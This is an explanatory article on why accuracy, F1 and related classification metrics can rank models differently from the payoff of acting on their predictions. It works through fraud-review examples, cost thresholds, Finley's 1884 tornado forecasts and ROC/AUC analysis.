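# Predictive accuracy and realised payoff: why classification metrics can mislead about the value of acting on a prediction

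## Predictions, actions and payoffs

Predictive accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that turn out to be right. Realised payoff is what somebody gained or lost by acting on them. Better predictions usually help, but the two quantities can move in opposite directions, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally and mistakes rarely cause equal losses. A bank loses the money when it lets a fraudulent payment through, but only a few minutes of an employee's time and some goodwill when it stops an honest one. A fraud detector that makes fewer errors than another can therefore still lose the bank more money.

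The rule that connects a prediction with a payoff takes only a few lines to derive, and weather forecasting, medicine and machine learning each have a version of it. But researchers who evaluate models mostly report measures that don't use it. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure for models that sort cases into two classes, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers.

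### Four outcomes and what they pay

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a class. When there are two classes, cases in which the outcome of interest occurs (such as a fraud, a disease or a default) are positive, and the rest are negative. The base rate is the share of cases that are positive. Most classifiers first produce a predicted probability, p, that a case is positive. The decision-maker then acts on the case if p is above a threshold and otherwise leaves it alone.

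Each decision has one of four outcomes. Acting on a case is a true positive if the case is positive and a false positive if it is negative. Not acting is a false negative if the case is positive and a true negative if it is negative. A payoff table assigns a gain or loss to each outcome.

Suppose a payment company handles 10,000 transactions, of which 200 are fraudulent, so the base rate is 2%. An employee can review any transaction at a cost of $10. A review that catches a fraud saves the $200 that the thief would have taken. If reviewing nothing counts as zero, the payoff table is:

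| | Fraud | Legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review | +$190 | −$10 |
| No review | $0 | $0 |

The $190 is the $200 saved minus the $10 for the review, which the company pays whatever the outcome. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) build their table the same way in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*. Every flagged transaction costs a fixed sum, because someone has to contact the card holder whether or not it is fraudulent, and every missed fraud costs the amount transferred.

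One could just as well enter a missed fraud as −$200 and a caught one as −$10. Both entries in the fraud column then drop by $200, and the better action stays the same. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that this holds for a constant added to either column. The totals do change, however, and are easy to get wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found an error in the table supplied with a public dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusals should be equal. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer of each of the four kinds, and is down 4, with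 a bank that has four repaid loans, and is up 4. The true difference is 8, but the published table gives 6.

### When to act

Take a transaction with fraud probability p. A review gains $190 with probability p and loses $10 with probability 1 − p, while no review gains nothing. So the company should review when

190p > 10(1 − p)

Adding 10p to both sides gives 200p > 10, or p > 5%.

The general case works the same way. Let b be how much better acting is than not acting when the case is positive; this is the cost of a false negative. Let h be how much better not acting is when the case is negative, which is the cost of a false positive. Acting has the higher expected payoff when

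p × b > (1 − p) × h

which rearranges to

p > h / (h + b) = c

The cost ratio c is the best threshold. It combines the four payoffs into one number, so doubling all the stakes changes how much money is at risk but not the decision. Here b is $190 rather than $200, because catching the fraud would have cost $10. Using $200 would give 10/210, or 4.8%. The error is small in this example but would be large if the action were expensive.

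A classifier is needed only if h and b are both positive. If a review cost more than $200, no probability could justify it, and if it cost nothing, the company might as well review everything.

A threshold of one half has no special status in the formula, though Ling and Sheng point out that traditional classifiers use it by default. It is right when the two errors cost the same, which *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes as a strong assumption. It is often rational to act on a case that is probably negative. Höppner and colleagues give the example of a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud. Letting it through loses €100 on average and checking it costs perhaps €10, so the bank should check it.

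In medicine the rule goes back to Pauker and Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If B is 190 and H is 10, this is 1/20, the same 5%. They also warn that the payoffs must not depend on p, and that for some diseases they do. For example, a patient who has had one blood clot may get another, and the new clot is both the diagnosis and the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. A doctor who includes it in both the probability and the payoffs counts it twice.

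The threshold can change substantially with the stakes. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives it from four costs for the detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke. Raising the assumed probability of a stroke from 2.5% to 5.5% lowers the threshold from 38.1% to 21.8%.

### The same rule in weather forecasting

Forecasters start from a simpler table, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to a 1922 paper by Ångström. A user can pay C for protection, such as gritting a road, or do nothing and lose L if bad weather comes. Protection costs C regardless of the weather, while doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of bad weather. The user should therefore protect when C < pL, or p > C/L.

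This is the cost-loss rule. For the payment company, C is $10 and L is $200, so C/L is again 5%. The two formulas look different only because h and b are measured relative to the better action in each column. Therefore h is C, b is L − C, and h + b is L.

Richardson cites a few published estimates of C/L: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. With ratios this low, all of these users should sometimes act even when the event probably won't happen.

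Users with different cost/loss ratios (C/L) should also act at different probabilities, so a plain yes/no forecast serves some of them badly. In Richardson's study of five-day rain forecasts from the winter of 2001–02, users with a C/L of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast from the yes/no version. Users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares one detailed model run with a set of 14 coarser runs that needed about as much computing. The coarser runs yield probabilities (if 7 of the 14 produce the event, its probability is a half), so each user can choose a threshold. From three days ahead onwards, every user did better with the coarser runs.

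### Default policies and regret

A company with no model can either act on every case or act on none. Richardson uses the cheaper policy as the baseline that a forecast has to beat. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, do the same in medicine, where the defaults are to treat all patients or none.

Reviewing all 10,000 transactions costs $100,000 and saves 200 × $200 = $40,000, a loss of $60,000. Reviewing nothing earns zero, so it is the better default. In general, acting on everything is better than acting on nothing when the base rate is above c. Here, the review cost would have to be below $4.

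With perfect foresight, a company would review only the 200 fraudulent transactions and earn the maximum payoff, 200 × $190 = $38,000. Regret is the average payoff lost compared with perfect foresight. Reviewing nothing has a regret of $3.80 per transaction, and reviewing everything has a regret of $9.80. Regret can also be calculated by adding $10 for each false positive and $190 for each false negative, then dividing by the number of transactions. The German loan table is a correct table of regrets, which may be why it looked plausible. Regret can be used to compare two policies on the same applicants, but it doesn't measure the change in the bank's assets.

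### Two fraud models

The company can choose between two models. Model A flags 100 transactions for review, of which 80 are frauds. Model B flags 1,000, of which 160 are frauds.

| Policy | Reviews | Frauds caught | Payoff, $10 review | Payoff, $40 review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 100 | 80 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 160 | $22,000 | −$8,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 200 | −$60,000 | −$360,000 |
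| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

At $10 a review, A saves 80 × $200 = $16,000 and spends $1,000, while B saves $32,000 and spends $10,000. B therefore saves $7,000 more after review costs, even though A classifies 98.6% of the transactions correctly and B only 91.2%. A's F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of frauds found, is also twice as high. B's 840 false alarms add heavily to its error count but cost only $8,400 in total, whereas A's 120 missed frauds cost $22,800. Regret per transaction is $2.30 for A and $1.60 for B.

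Then the price of a review rises to $40, perhaps because the work now needs a specialist. With the same transactions and predictions, A still earns $12,000, but B loses $8,000. The company would do better to review nothing than to use B.

The threshold rule explains the reversal. Moving from A to B adds 900 reviews and catches 80 more frauds, so about 8.9% of the extra reviews catch a fraud. At $10 a review, the company needs more than 5% of them to catch one, so B is the better choice. At $40 it needs more than 20%, so A is better. The models tie when a review costs about $17.80, which is 8.9% of $200. The predictions and their accuracy are not enough to calculate that figure. B stops being worth using at all at $32 a review, because 16% of its flags are frauds, and A stops being worth using at $160.

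At $40, acting on B's list of 1,000 flags loses money, but this does not show that B is a bad model at that cost. If B supplies probabilities, the company can raise the threshold to 20% and review a shorter list, which may or may not beat A's. If B supplies only the flags, the company cannot change the threshold, just as the users of the yes/no weather forecast could not.

### What the example takes for granted

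The company in this example knows that every fraud costs $200 and every review costs $10. Real frauds vary in size, and other costs may matter too. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a working system at Amazon whose payoff table also includes the profit on an honest order and a "friction" cost for investigating an honest customer. Such figures are often guesses. In *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, Bontempi (2022) compared errors in the estimated costs with equally large errors in the estimated probability, and found that the cost errors could be more harmful. In some settings they raised the expected loss to about three times the lowest achievable. It is unclear how far this result applies elsewhere, because what counts as "equally large" depends on the scale of the costs, which Bontempi set at 0.3 and 0.5. Still, a company that spends far more time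 refining its probabilities than estimating the cost of a fraud is probably dividing its time badly.

It must also make sense to average the stakes. Richardson notes that the cost-loss model assumes a user who cares only about the long-run average expense. That assumption is reasonable for a firm with thousands of small transactions, but less so for someone whom a single loss would ruin.

The 5% rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of transactions with a predicted fraud probability of 5% should turn out to be frauds. Höppner and colleagues warn that scores which only rank transactions from most to least suspicious aren't enough. The rule treats each case separately, as if an employee were always free to do another review.

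The payoff also depends on how well the action works. In NOAA's version of the model, protection is assumed to avert the whole loss. If reviewing a fraud stopped it only half the time, the average saving would be $100 and the threshold for review would double to 10%.

Finally, the company pays $10 for a review whatever the chance of fraud, whereas in a betting market the price moves with the probability. Someone who correctly gives a horse a 30% chance of winning will only break even on average by betting at odds that imply 30%.

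## Accuracy, F1 and rare outcomes

If the payment company had chosen between its two fraud models by accuracy, or by F1, it would have picked the one that earns less. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, with recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags. It is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Model A has a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. For model B the figures are 16% and 80%.

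| Policy | Errors | Accuracy | F1 | Payoff, $10 review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 140 | 98.6% | 0.53 | $15,000 |
| Model B | 880 | 91.2% | 0.27 | $22,000 |
| Review nothing | 200 | 98.0% | 0 | $0 |
| Review everything | 9,800 | 2.0% | 0.04 | −$60,000 |

Accuracy even ranks B below reviewing nothing. F1 correctly ranks B higher, but it also ranks reviewing everything above reviewing nothing, although reviewing everything would cost the company $60,000. F1 always ranks those two policies this way because reviewing nothing catches no fraud, and a policy with no true positives scores zero.

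### Finley's tornadoes

The best-known case of this problem is from 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for 18 districts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them into one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, without "any study of the meteorological record".

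Gilbert proposed leaving out the 2,680 easy cases. He divided the 28 correct tornado forecasts by the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives a ratio, J, of 0.23. Since F1 = 2J/(1 + J), J and F1 always rank forecasters in the same order, and Finley's F1 is 0.37. Gilbert wasn't satisfied with J because it tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones. He therefore subtracted the hits that guessing would have produced (about 2 of the 28), which lowered the score to 0.22.

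Other replies followed within months. In *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, the philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that some of Finley's forecasts came from an infallible forecaster and the rest from a random guesser, and asked what share came from the infallible one. That share equals the fraction of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the fraction of occasions without a tornado on which he forecast one, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.14 from another formula. A few years later he wrote that Finley's percentage strikingly illustrated "the worthlessness of such computations". In *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, Beh counts these replies among the first serious attempts to measure how two categorical variables are associated, 15 to 20 years before the work of Galton and Pearson.

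So the same forecasts scored 0.97, 0.23, 0.22, 0.52 and 0.14, and none of these numbers tells anyone whether to act on a tornado forecast. Peirce's paper also contained a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first analytical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth. The threshold rule gives an answer for Finley. Compared with silence, his forecasts add 28 warnings that come true and 72 that don't, so they are worth having if

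28b > 72h

where b is the cost of a miss and h the cost of a false alarm. A miss has to cost about 2.6 times as much as a false alarm. For a family with a storm cellar the ratio is surely much higher, provided the warning comes in time. The army took a different view of the costs. According to the US National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen stopped the forecasts in 1887, in the belief that a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. He may well have been wrong, but he was at least arguing about h and b. In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that "the proper test of the service is its value to the community", and compared the gains from official forecasts with what people would have gained by relying on experience and weather signs.

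### Accuracy as regret at equal costs

Flores and colleagues prove an identity that shows exactly which payoffs accuracy assumes. Rescale the costs of the two errors so that they add up to 1. A false positive then costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. (The company's $10 and $190 become 0.05 and 0.95.) Over n cases, regret is

R(c) = [c × FP + (1 − c) × FN] / n

With c = 1/2, both errors have the same weight:

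R(1/2) = (FP + FN) / 2n

FP + FN is the total number of errors, so (FP + FN)/n is 1 − accuracy. Therefore

accuracy = 1 − 2 × R(1/2)

Model A makes 140 errors in 10,000 cases. Its regret at c = 1/2 is 0.007, and 1 − 0.014 is 98.6%.

The identity holds for any set of decisions, whatever threshold produced them. So if a user's two kinds of error cost the same, the more accurate model is also the one with less regret. The payment company's errors would cost the same if a review cost $100 instead of the actual $10. A false alarm would then waste $100, and a missed fraud would forgo $200 − $100 = $100. A would earn $6,000, reviewing nothing would earn $0 and B would lose $68,000. Accuracy ranks them in the same order.

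The assumption looks stranger in other settings. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing it equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and the assumption implies that this side effect is half as bad as death.

### Rare cases and unequal costs

The fraud example has both a low base rate, often called "imbalanced data", and unequal costs. These cause different problems, though people often blame accuracy's failures on imbalance. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) lists them as separate reasons why metrics disagree.

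When both kinds of error cost the same, a low base rate makes accuracy scores hard to read, but accuracy still ranks policies correctly, as the identity implies. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective, and loses $100 for each defective part it ships or good part it scraps. Passing every part is 99% accurate and loses $10,000. An inspection model that makes 80 errors is 99.2% accurate and loses $8,000. The improvement in accuracy looks negligible because a score of 99% takes no skill and every sensible policy scores close to it.

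When errors have unequal costs, accuracy can rank models in the wrong order even if neither outcome is rare. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 transactions are fraudulent, and that a miss costs $190 and a false alarm $10, as before. One model misses 50 frauds and raises 50 false alarms, so it is 90% accurate. Another misses 10 frauds and raises 190 false alarms, so it is 80% accurate. The more accurate model's errors cost $10,000, compared with $3,800 for the other model.

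*Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) notes that the ratio of negatives to positives and the ratio of their costs have similar effects and multiply into a single factor. That is one reason people confuse the two. The payment company handles 49 honest transactions for every fraud, and a false alarm costs 1/19 as much as a miss, so its factor is 49/19, or about 2.6. Flagging one more percent of the honest transactions costs $980, while missing one more percent of the frauds costs $380. Halving the fraud rate would change the factor about as much as doubling the cost of a false alarm.

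In a decision about a single transaction, the base rate is already included in the probability p, and the costs set the threshold. When fraud becomes rarer, fewer transactions reach a 5% probability of fraud, but 5% is still the right threshold.

### What balanced accuracy assumes

The standard remedy for a low base rate is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negative cases that the model does not flag. *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018) explains that ordinary accuracy weights these two rates by the shares of positive and negative cases, whereas balanced accuracy weights them equally. A model that never flags anything therefore has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however rare the positives are. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the measure as accuracy on a balanced dataset. Peirce's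 score for Finley is balanced accuracy on another scale (twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1). *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes this equivalence under the score's modern name, informedness.

Balanced accuracy also assumes a cost ratio. One missed fraud lowers it by 1/(2 × 200), and one false alarm lowers it by 1/(2 × 9,800). A miss therefore counts 49 times as much as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 2%. This threshold equals the base rate, as it would for any dataset. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) states the assumption as a default under which informedness balances the total cost of the negatives against the total cost of the positives.

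For the payment company, a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. Accuracy weights the two errors equally, which is far too low a ratio for misses, while balanced accuracy uses a ratio of 49, which is too high. Balanced accuracy scores A at 69.9% and B at 85.7%. This ranks them correctly when a review costs $10, but the scores stay the same when a review costs $40 and B loses money. For Finley's tornado forecasts the implied ratio is 54, so his 72 false alarms lower Peirce's score by less than 0.03. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian guide to scoring forecasts, notes that this score approaches the hit rate when events are rare. Balanced accuracy is suitable for someone who loses 54 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm, but the rarity of tornadoes is no evidence that anyone does.

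Some developers change the training data instead, for example by duplicating the rare cases. Langevin, Adams and colleagues, in *Improving economic decision-making in class-imbalanced learning environments*, warn that common sampling techniques make it harder to interpret a model's output as the probability the 5% rule requires.

### The same detector at a lower base rate

Accuracy and precision both depend on the mix of cases in the test. If the mix is different in use, so are the scores, even if the model handles each kind of case exactly as before. Let r be recall, f the share of negative cases that the model flags, and π the base rate. Then

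precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Model A has r = 40% and f = 0.2%, while B has r = 80% and f = 8.6%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 transactions at three base rates, assuming each review costs $10.

| Base rate | A's precision | A's payoff | B's precision | B's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.5% | $380,000 | 90% | $756,000 |
| 2% | 80% | $15,000 | 16% | $22,000 |
| 0.2% | 28% | $1,300 | 1.8% | −$5,500 |

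A developer who tested B on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments would report that 90% of its flags are right, but at the company only 16% are. If fraud then became ten times rarer, fewer than 2% of B's flags would be right. B would lose money, because it breaks even at a base rate of about 0.56%.

*Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), which tries to recognise rare conditions in images from a swallowed camera, calls this the "base-rate wall". When π is very small, precision is roughly rπ/f, so it falls in proportion to the base rate. B is already close to this proportional decline at a base rate of 2%. A raises so few false alarms that its precision falls more slowly at first.

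Accuracy can rise while precision falls. When the base rate drops from 2% to 0.2%, A's precision falls from 80% to 28%, but its accuracy rises from 98.6% to 99.7% because there are fewer frauds to miss. Reviewing nothing would then be more accurate, at 99.8%, but would earn $1,300 less than A.

These figures assume that frauds and honest payments each look the same as they did in the test, and that the company keeps using the old flags. If it knew that fraud had become rarer, it could lower all the probabilities accordingly and keep the 5% threshold, which would shorten B's list.

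### The threshold implied by F1

F1 has no term for true negatives. This does no harm in the payment company's case, though critics often object to it. If the company processed another 90,000 honest transactions and A correctly left them all alone, A's accuracy would rise to 99.9% but its F1 would stay at 0.53. Its payoff would also stay the same, because leaving an honest transaction alone earns nothing.

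The weights on the errors do more damage. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where a model should draw the line if its only aim is a high F1. TP + FP is the number of flagged cases and TP + FN is the number of positive cases, so the formula can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (flagged cases + positive cases)

Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p to the top of this fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises if 2p/1 is larger than the fraction already is:

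2p > F1, or p > F1/2

F1 is maximised by flagging cases in order of probability, starting with the most probable, and stopping when the next case's probability is no more than half the current F1. So with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest attainable F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

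If 0.53 is the best F1 that can be achieved with A's probabilities, the threshold that achieves it is about 27%, but the company should review every transaction with a fraud probability above 5%. With the higher threshold, a transaction with a 20% chance of fraud would go unreviewed, although a $10 review of it saves $40 on average. A threshold of 27% would suit a company whose reviews cost $53 each.

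This threshold also changes with the model. If a better model reached an F1 of 0.9, the threshold would rise to 45%, even though frauds and reviews still cost the same. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with the usual cost-based rule, which sets the threshold from the costs of the two errors alone. They also show that the decision about one case depends on the other cases in the batch. A case with a probability of 10% is flagged if it is the most probable one in its batch. But if there are many other cases, all with a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3, and a case needs a probability above 1/3 to be flagged.

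Oddly, if a model has no information and gives every case the base rate π as its probability, flagging every case maximises F1. Doing so gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). The optimal threshold is half of that, π/(1 + π), which is less than π, so every case is above it. Flagging everything loses the payment company $60,000. Lipton and colleagues found the same behaviour when they tagged biomedical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. When a model had lost the features that predict a rare term, tuning for F1 term by term led it to assign that term frequently.

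When the action is expensive, F1 has the opposite fault. Suppose that 100 of 200 machines are about to fail, and that replacing a part costs $190 and prevents $200 of damage if the machine was about to fail. A model flags 100 machines, of which 90 are about to fail, so it has 10 false positives and 10 false negatives. Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are all 0.9. Replacing the part in every flagged machine costs 100 × $190 = $19,000 and avoids 90 × $200 = $18,000 of damage, so the owner loses $1,000 compared with replacing nothing. The cost ratio is 190/200, so a replacement is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 95%. Tuning for F1 cannot produce that threshold, because the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, and so at most 50%.

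### The case for F1

F1 comes from information retrieval, where it makes more sense. If 50 of ten million documents bear on a legal dispute, almost any search for them, including one that returns nothing, would be more than 99.99% accurate. On the open web, nobody can count the irrelevant documents that a search correctly left out. Calculating F1 doesn't require that count, though it does require an estimate of how many relevant documents the search missed. The searcher wastes time on irrelevant results and may lose something by missing a relevant one, but usually can't put a price on either.

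Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, acknowledges that the F-measure is among the most common measures in information retrieval, but argues that it rests on a mistake and is unsuitable in most contexts. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues instead that the features critics attack are properties rather than shortcomings, and that the problem at hand should determine which properties a measure needs. This is a reasonable defence of F1 in document search, but it doesn't help much in fraud detection, where the costs of errors are known.

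A user who cares more about misses than false alarms can use a weighted version, Fβ, which treats recall as β times as important as precision. By the same argument as before, the threshold that maximises Fβ is the best attainable Fβ divided by 1 + β². With β = 3, the threshold is a tenth of the best score, or 5% if that score is 0.5. But the best score rises as the model improves, so the company would have to choose β again each time to stay at a threshold it already knew.

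### Macro F1

With more than two classes, researchers often calculate F1 for each class and take the plain average, called macro F1, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) gives an example from a collection of Reuters news stories. One method always predicted the common label "earn". It scored 41.6 out of 100 on micro F1, which pools the counts for all labels, but only 10.9 on macro F1. With a method that stopped overusing "earn", micro F1 hardly changed, but macro F1 rose to 38.2, a difference that matters to anyone who needs the rarer labels.

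The equal treatment is only partial, however. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that each class's score still depends on how common the other classes are. Macro F1 also treats all misclassifications as equally bad. *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) predicts how people rate their own health, and notes that for someone in "very poor" health, predicting "very good" counts as no worse an error than predicting "poor". The paper therefore also reports how many classes each prediction is from the true one.

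A more basic criticism comes from Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's Regret*. They work out which diagnosis a model should give one more patient in order to raise macro F1. In a large dataset, it is the class k with the highest value of

(p_k − F1_k/2) / D_k

where p_k is the patient's probability of having condition k, F1_k is the model's score on that condition so far, and D_k is the number of patients the model has assigned to k plus the number who have it. Apart from p_k, everything in the formula describes other patients.

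Suppose that a patient has a 60% chance of a common condition, for which F1 is 0.9 and D is 2,000, and a 30% chance of a rare one, for which F1 is 0.4 and D is 100. The value is 0.000075 for the common condition and 0.001 for the rare one, so the model should diagnose the rare condition. If F1 for the rare condition had been 0.8, its value would have been negative and the model should have diagnosed the common condition instead, even though the patient's probabilities and the harm from a wrong diagnosis were the same.

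Poor performance on a class can thus make a model favour it. But false alarms can have the opposite effect, because they increase D_k. This may explain why *Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy* finds that the predictions that maximise macro F1 stop giving a rare class extra weight once its precision has become very low.

*Pandora's Regret* also tests how much this matters when choosing a model. The researchers took 597 image models and simulated a doctor who tests for one condition after another until finding the right one, at US Medicare prices ranging from $75 for a visit to a dermatologist to $384 for a full melanoma work-up. They then compared the models' ranking by total cost with their ranking on each metric, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical. For skin lesions, the correlation was 0.74 for macro F1, 0.77 for accuracy and 0.86 for the researchers'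 own score, which they designed for this kind of search. For retinal scans, the figures were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.90. Macro F1 was therefore a noticeably worse guide to cost than the researchers' score for skin lesions, but nearly as good for retinal scans. The costs come from a simplified simulation with perfect tests, so the gaps in a real clinic could be larger or smaller.

### Which metrics researchers use

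The 2025 survey by Flores and colleagues gives separate figures for its three conferences: ICML, on machine learning in general; FAccT, on fairness and accountability; and CHIL, on health. Among papers with two-class classifiers, the shares that reported each metric were:

| Metric | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUC | not given (below accuracy) | not given (below accuracy) | 78.8% |
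| Area under the precision–recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Most other metrics, including F1, appeared in less than a quarter of the papers at each conference.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, read the papers. A stronger model then reread those that Haiku had identified as containing two-class classifiers and confirmed the general pattern. The researchers checked only a handful. They found the model reliable on accuracy and AUC, but less clearly so on precision and recall, which a paper may mention only because it plots a precision-recall curve. The percentages are therefore approximate, but they seem unlikely to be wrong enough to move accuracy from the top at ICML and FAccT.

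The survey can't show how many of these papers would have reached a different conclusion with another metric. Many compare learning methods on standard datasets, where no one acts on the predictions and there is no payoff table. The health researchers at CHIL work closer to real decisions and mostly prefer AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases and needs no threshold.

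## Ranking measures and limited capacity

A fraud team that can review only 100 payments a day will take the 100 that look most suspicious. It makes no difference whether the model gives those payments a probability of 3% or 60%, as long as it ranks the right ones highest. A hospital with ten free intensive-care beds and a charity that can afford 5,000 phone calls are in the same position. Only the order of the cases matters to them, and several measures assess only that order.

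### Precision among the top k

Suppose the team reviews the k highest-ranked payments. Precision at k is the share of them that are fraudulent, and lift is that share divided by the base rate. Model A's 100 flags had a precision of 80%, so its lift is 40, which means the list contains 40 times as many frauds as a random list of the same length would on average.

When k is fixed and every fraud is worth the same, precision at k orders models exactly as payoff does. A list with TP frauds earns

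200 × TP − 10k

and the second term is the same for every model. Flores and colleagues prove the general version. If the two error costs add up to 1 and there are M positive cases, the errors cost ck + (1 − c)M − TP in total, and only TP depends on the model. Recall at k and lift therefore give the same order too. Since this holds for any c, the team can choose between two models without knowing what a review costs.

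The team does need to know the cost of a review to decide whether the reviews are worth doing. At 10% precision, reviews make money if they cost $10 each but lose money at $40. The team also can't use precision to compare lists of different lengths. Model B had a fifth of A's precision but earned more at $10 a review. A quota can also be too large. If the quota is 100 and only 60 payments have a fraud probability above 5%, the other 40 reviews lose money on average, unless the reviewers are on a salary and would otherwise be idle. And if frauds differ in size, the list with fewer frauds may save more money, which is why researchers who predict which customers will leave have developed measures based on profit.

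Measures that cover the whole dataset are a poor guide to how well a model picks the top of a list. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* proves that accuracy, calibration error, log loss and the Brier score do not order models by precision at k, or by any weighted average of precision at k over values of k smaller than the full dataset. For example, lowering a payment's predicted fraud probability from 2% to 1% changes its log loss, but the payment stays out of the top k either way.

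### The ROC curve and AUC

Often nobody knows k when choosing a model, because staffing changes or branches have different capacities. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the results for every possible k. It has a point for each case in the ranking, starting with the most suspicious. The vertical axis shows the share of positives flagged so far (recall), and the horizontal axis shows the share of negatives flagged so far. The curve for a perfect ranking goes straight up to the top left corner and then across, while the curve for a random one follows the diagonal. The plot comes from post-war radar research. According to Flores and colleagues, it spread through the psychology of perception to radiology, and later proved useful in machine learning because some popular methods gave very inaccurate probabilities.

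Costs determine where on the curve to stop. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the best point as the one where the slope of the curve equals

(1 − π)/π × c/(1 − c)

where π is the base rate. For the payment company this is 49 × 1/19, or about 2.6. Model A is the point with 0.2% of negatives and 40% of positives flagged, and B is the point with 8.6% and 80%. The line between them has a slope of about 4.8. That is steeper than 2.6, so moving from A to B pays. At $40 a review the required slope is 12.25, and the company should stay at A.

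Many analysts instead choose the point farthest above the diagonal, where the slope is 1. That point maximises balanced accuracy, so it is the right choice only if c equals the base rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried this method on 4,658 people from a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. It gave a threshold of 30.6%. Treating everyone was a better policy for a doctor or patient whose own threshold was much lower than that, and treating no one was better if it was much higher.

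AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so it is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year used it. They add that the Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1) is the most widely used measure for credit scorecards in British and EU retail banking.

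### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose the company has 10,000 transactions, 200 of them fraudulent, and the usual payoffs. Model P gives high scores to all payments on the kind of account that fraudsters use, but it doesn't separate the frauds from the honest payments on those accounts, so all 200 frauds are spread evenly through its top 2,000 cases. Model Q detects one scam perfectly and nothing else, so it ranks 100 frauds at the top and scatters the other 100 at random through the rest.

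P ranks each fraud above the 8,000 honest payments outside the top 2,000 and, on average, above half of the 1,800 inside it, so its AUC is 8,900/9,800, or about 0.91. Q ranks half of the frauds above every honest payment and the other half above 50% of the honest payments, so its AUC is 0.75.

| | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Frauds in the top 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Payoff from 100 reviews | $1,000 | $19,000 |
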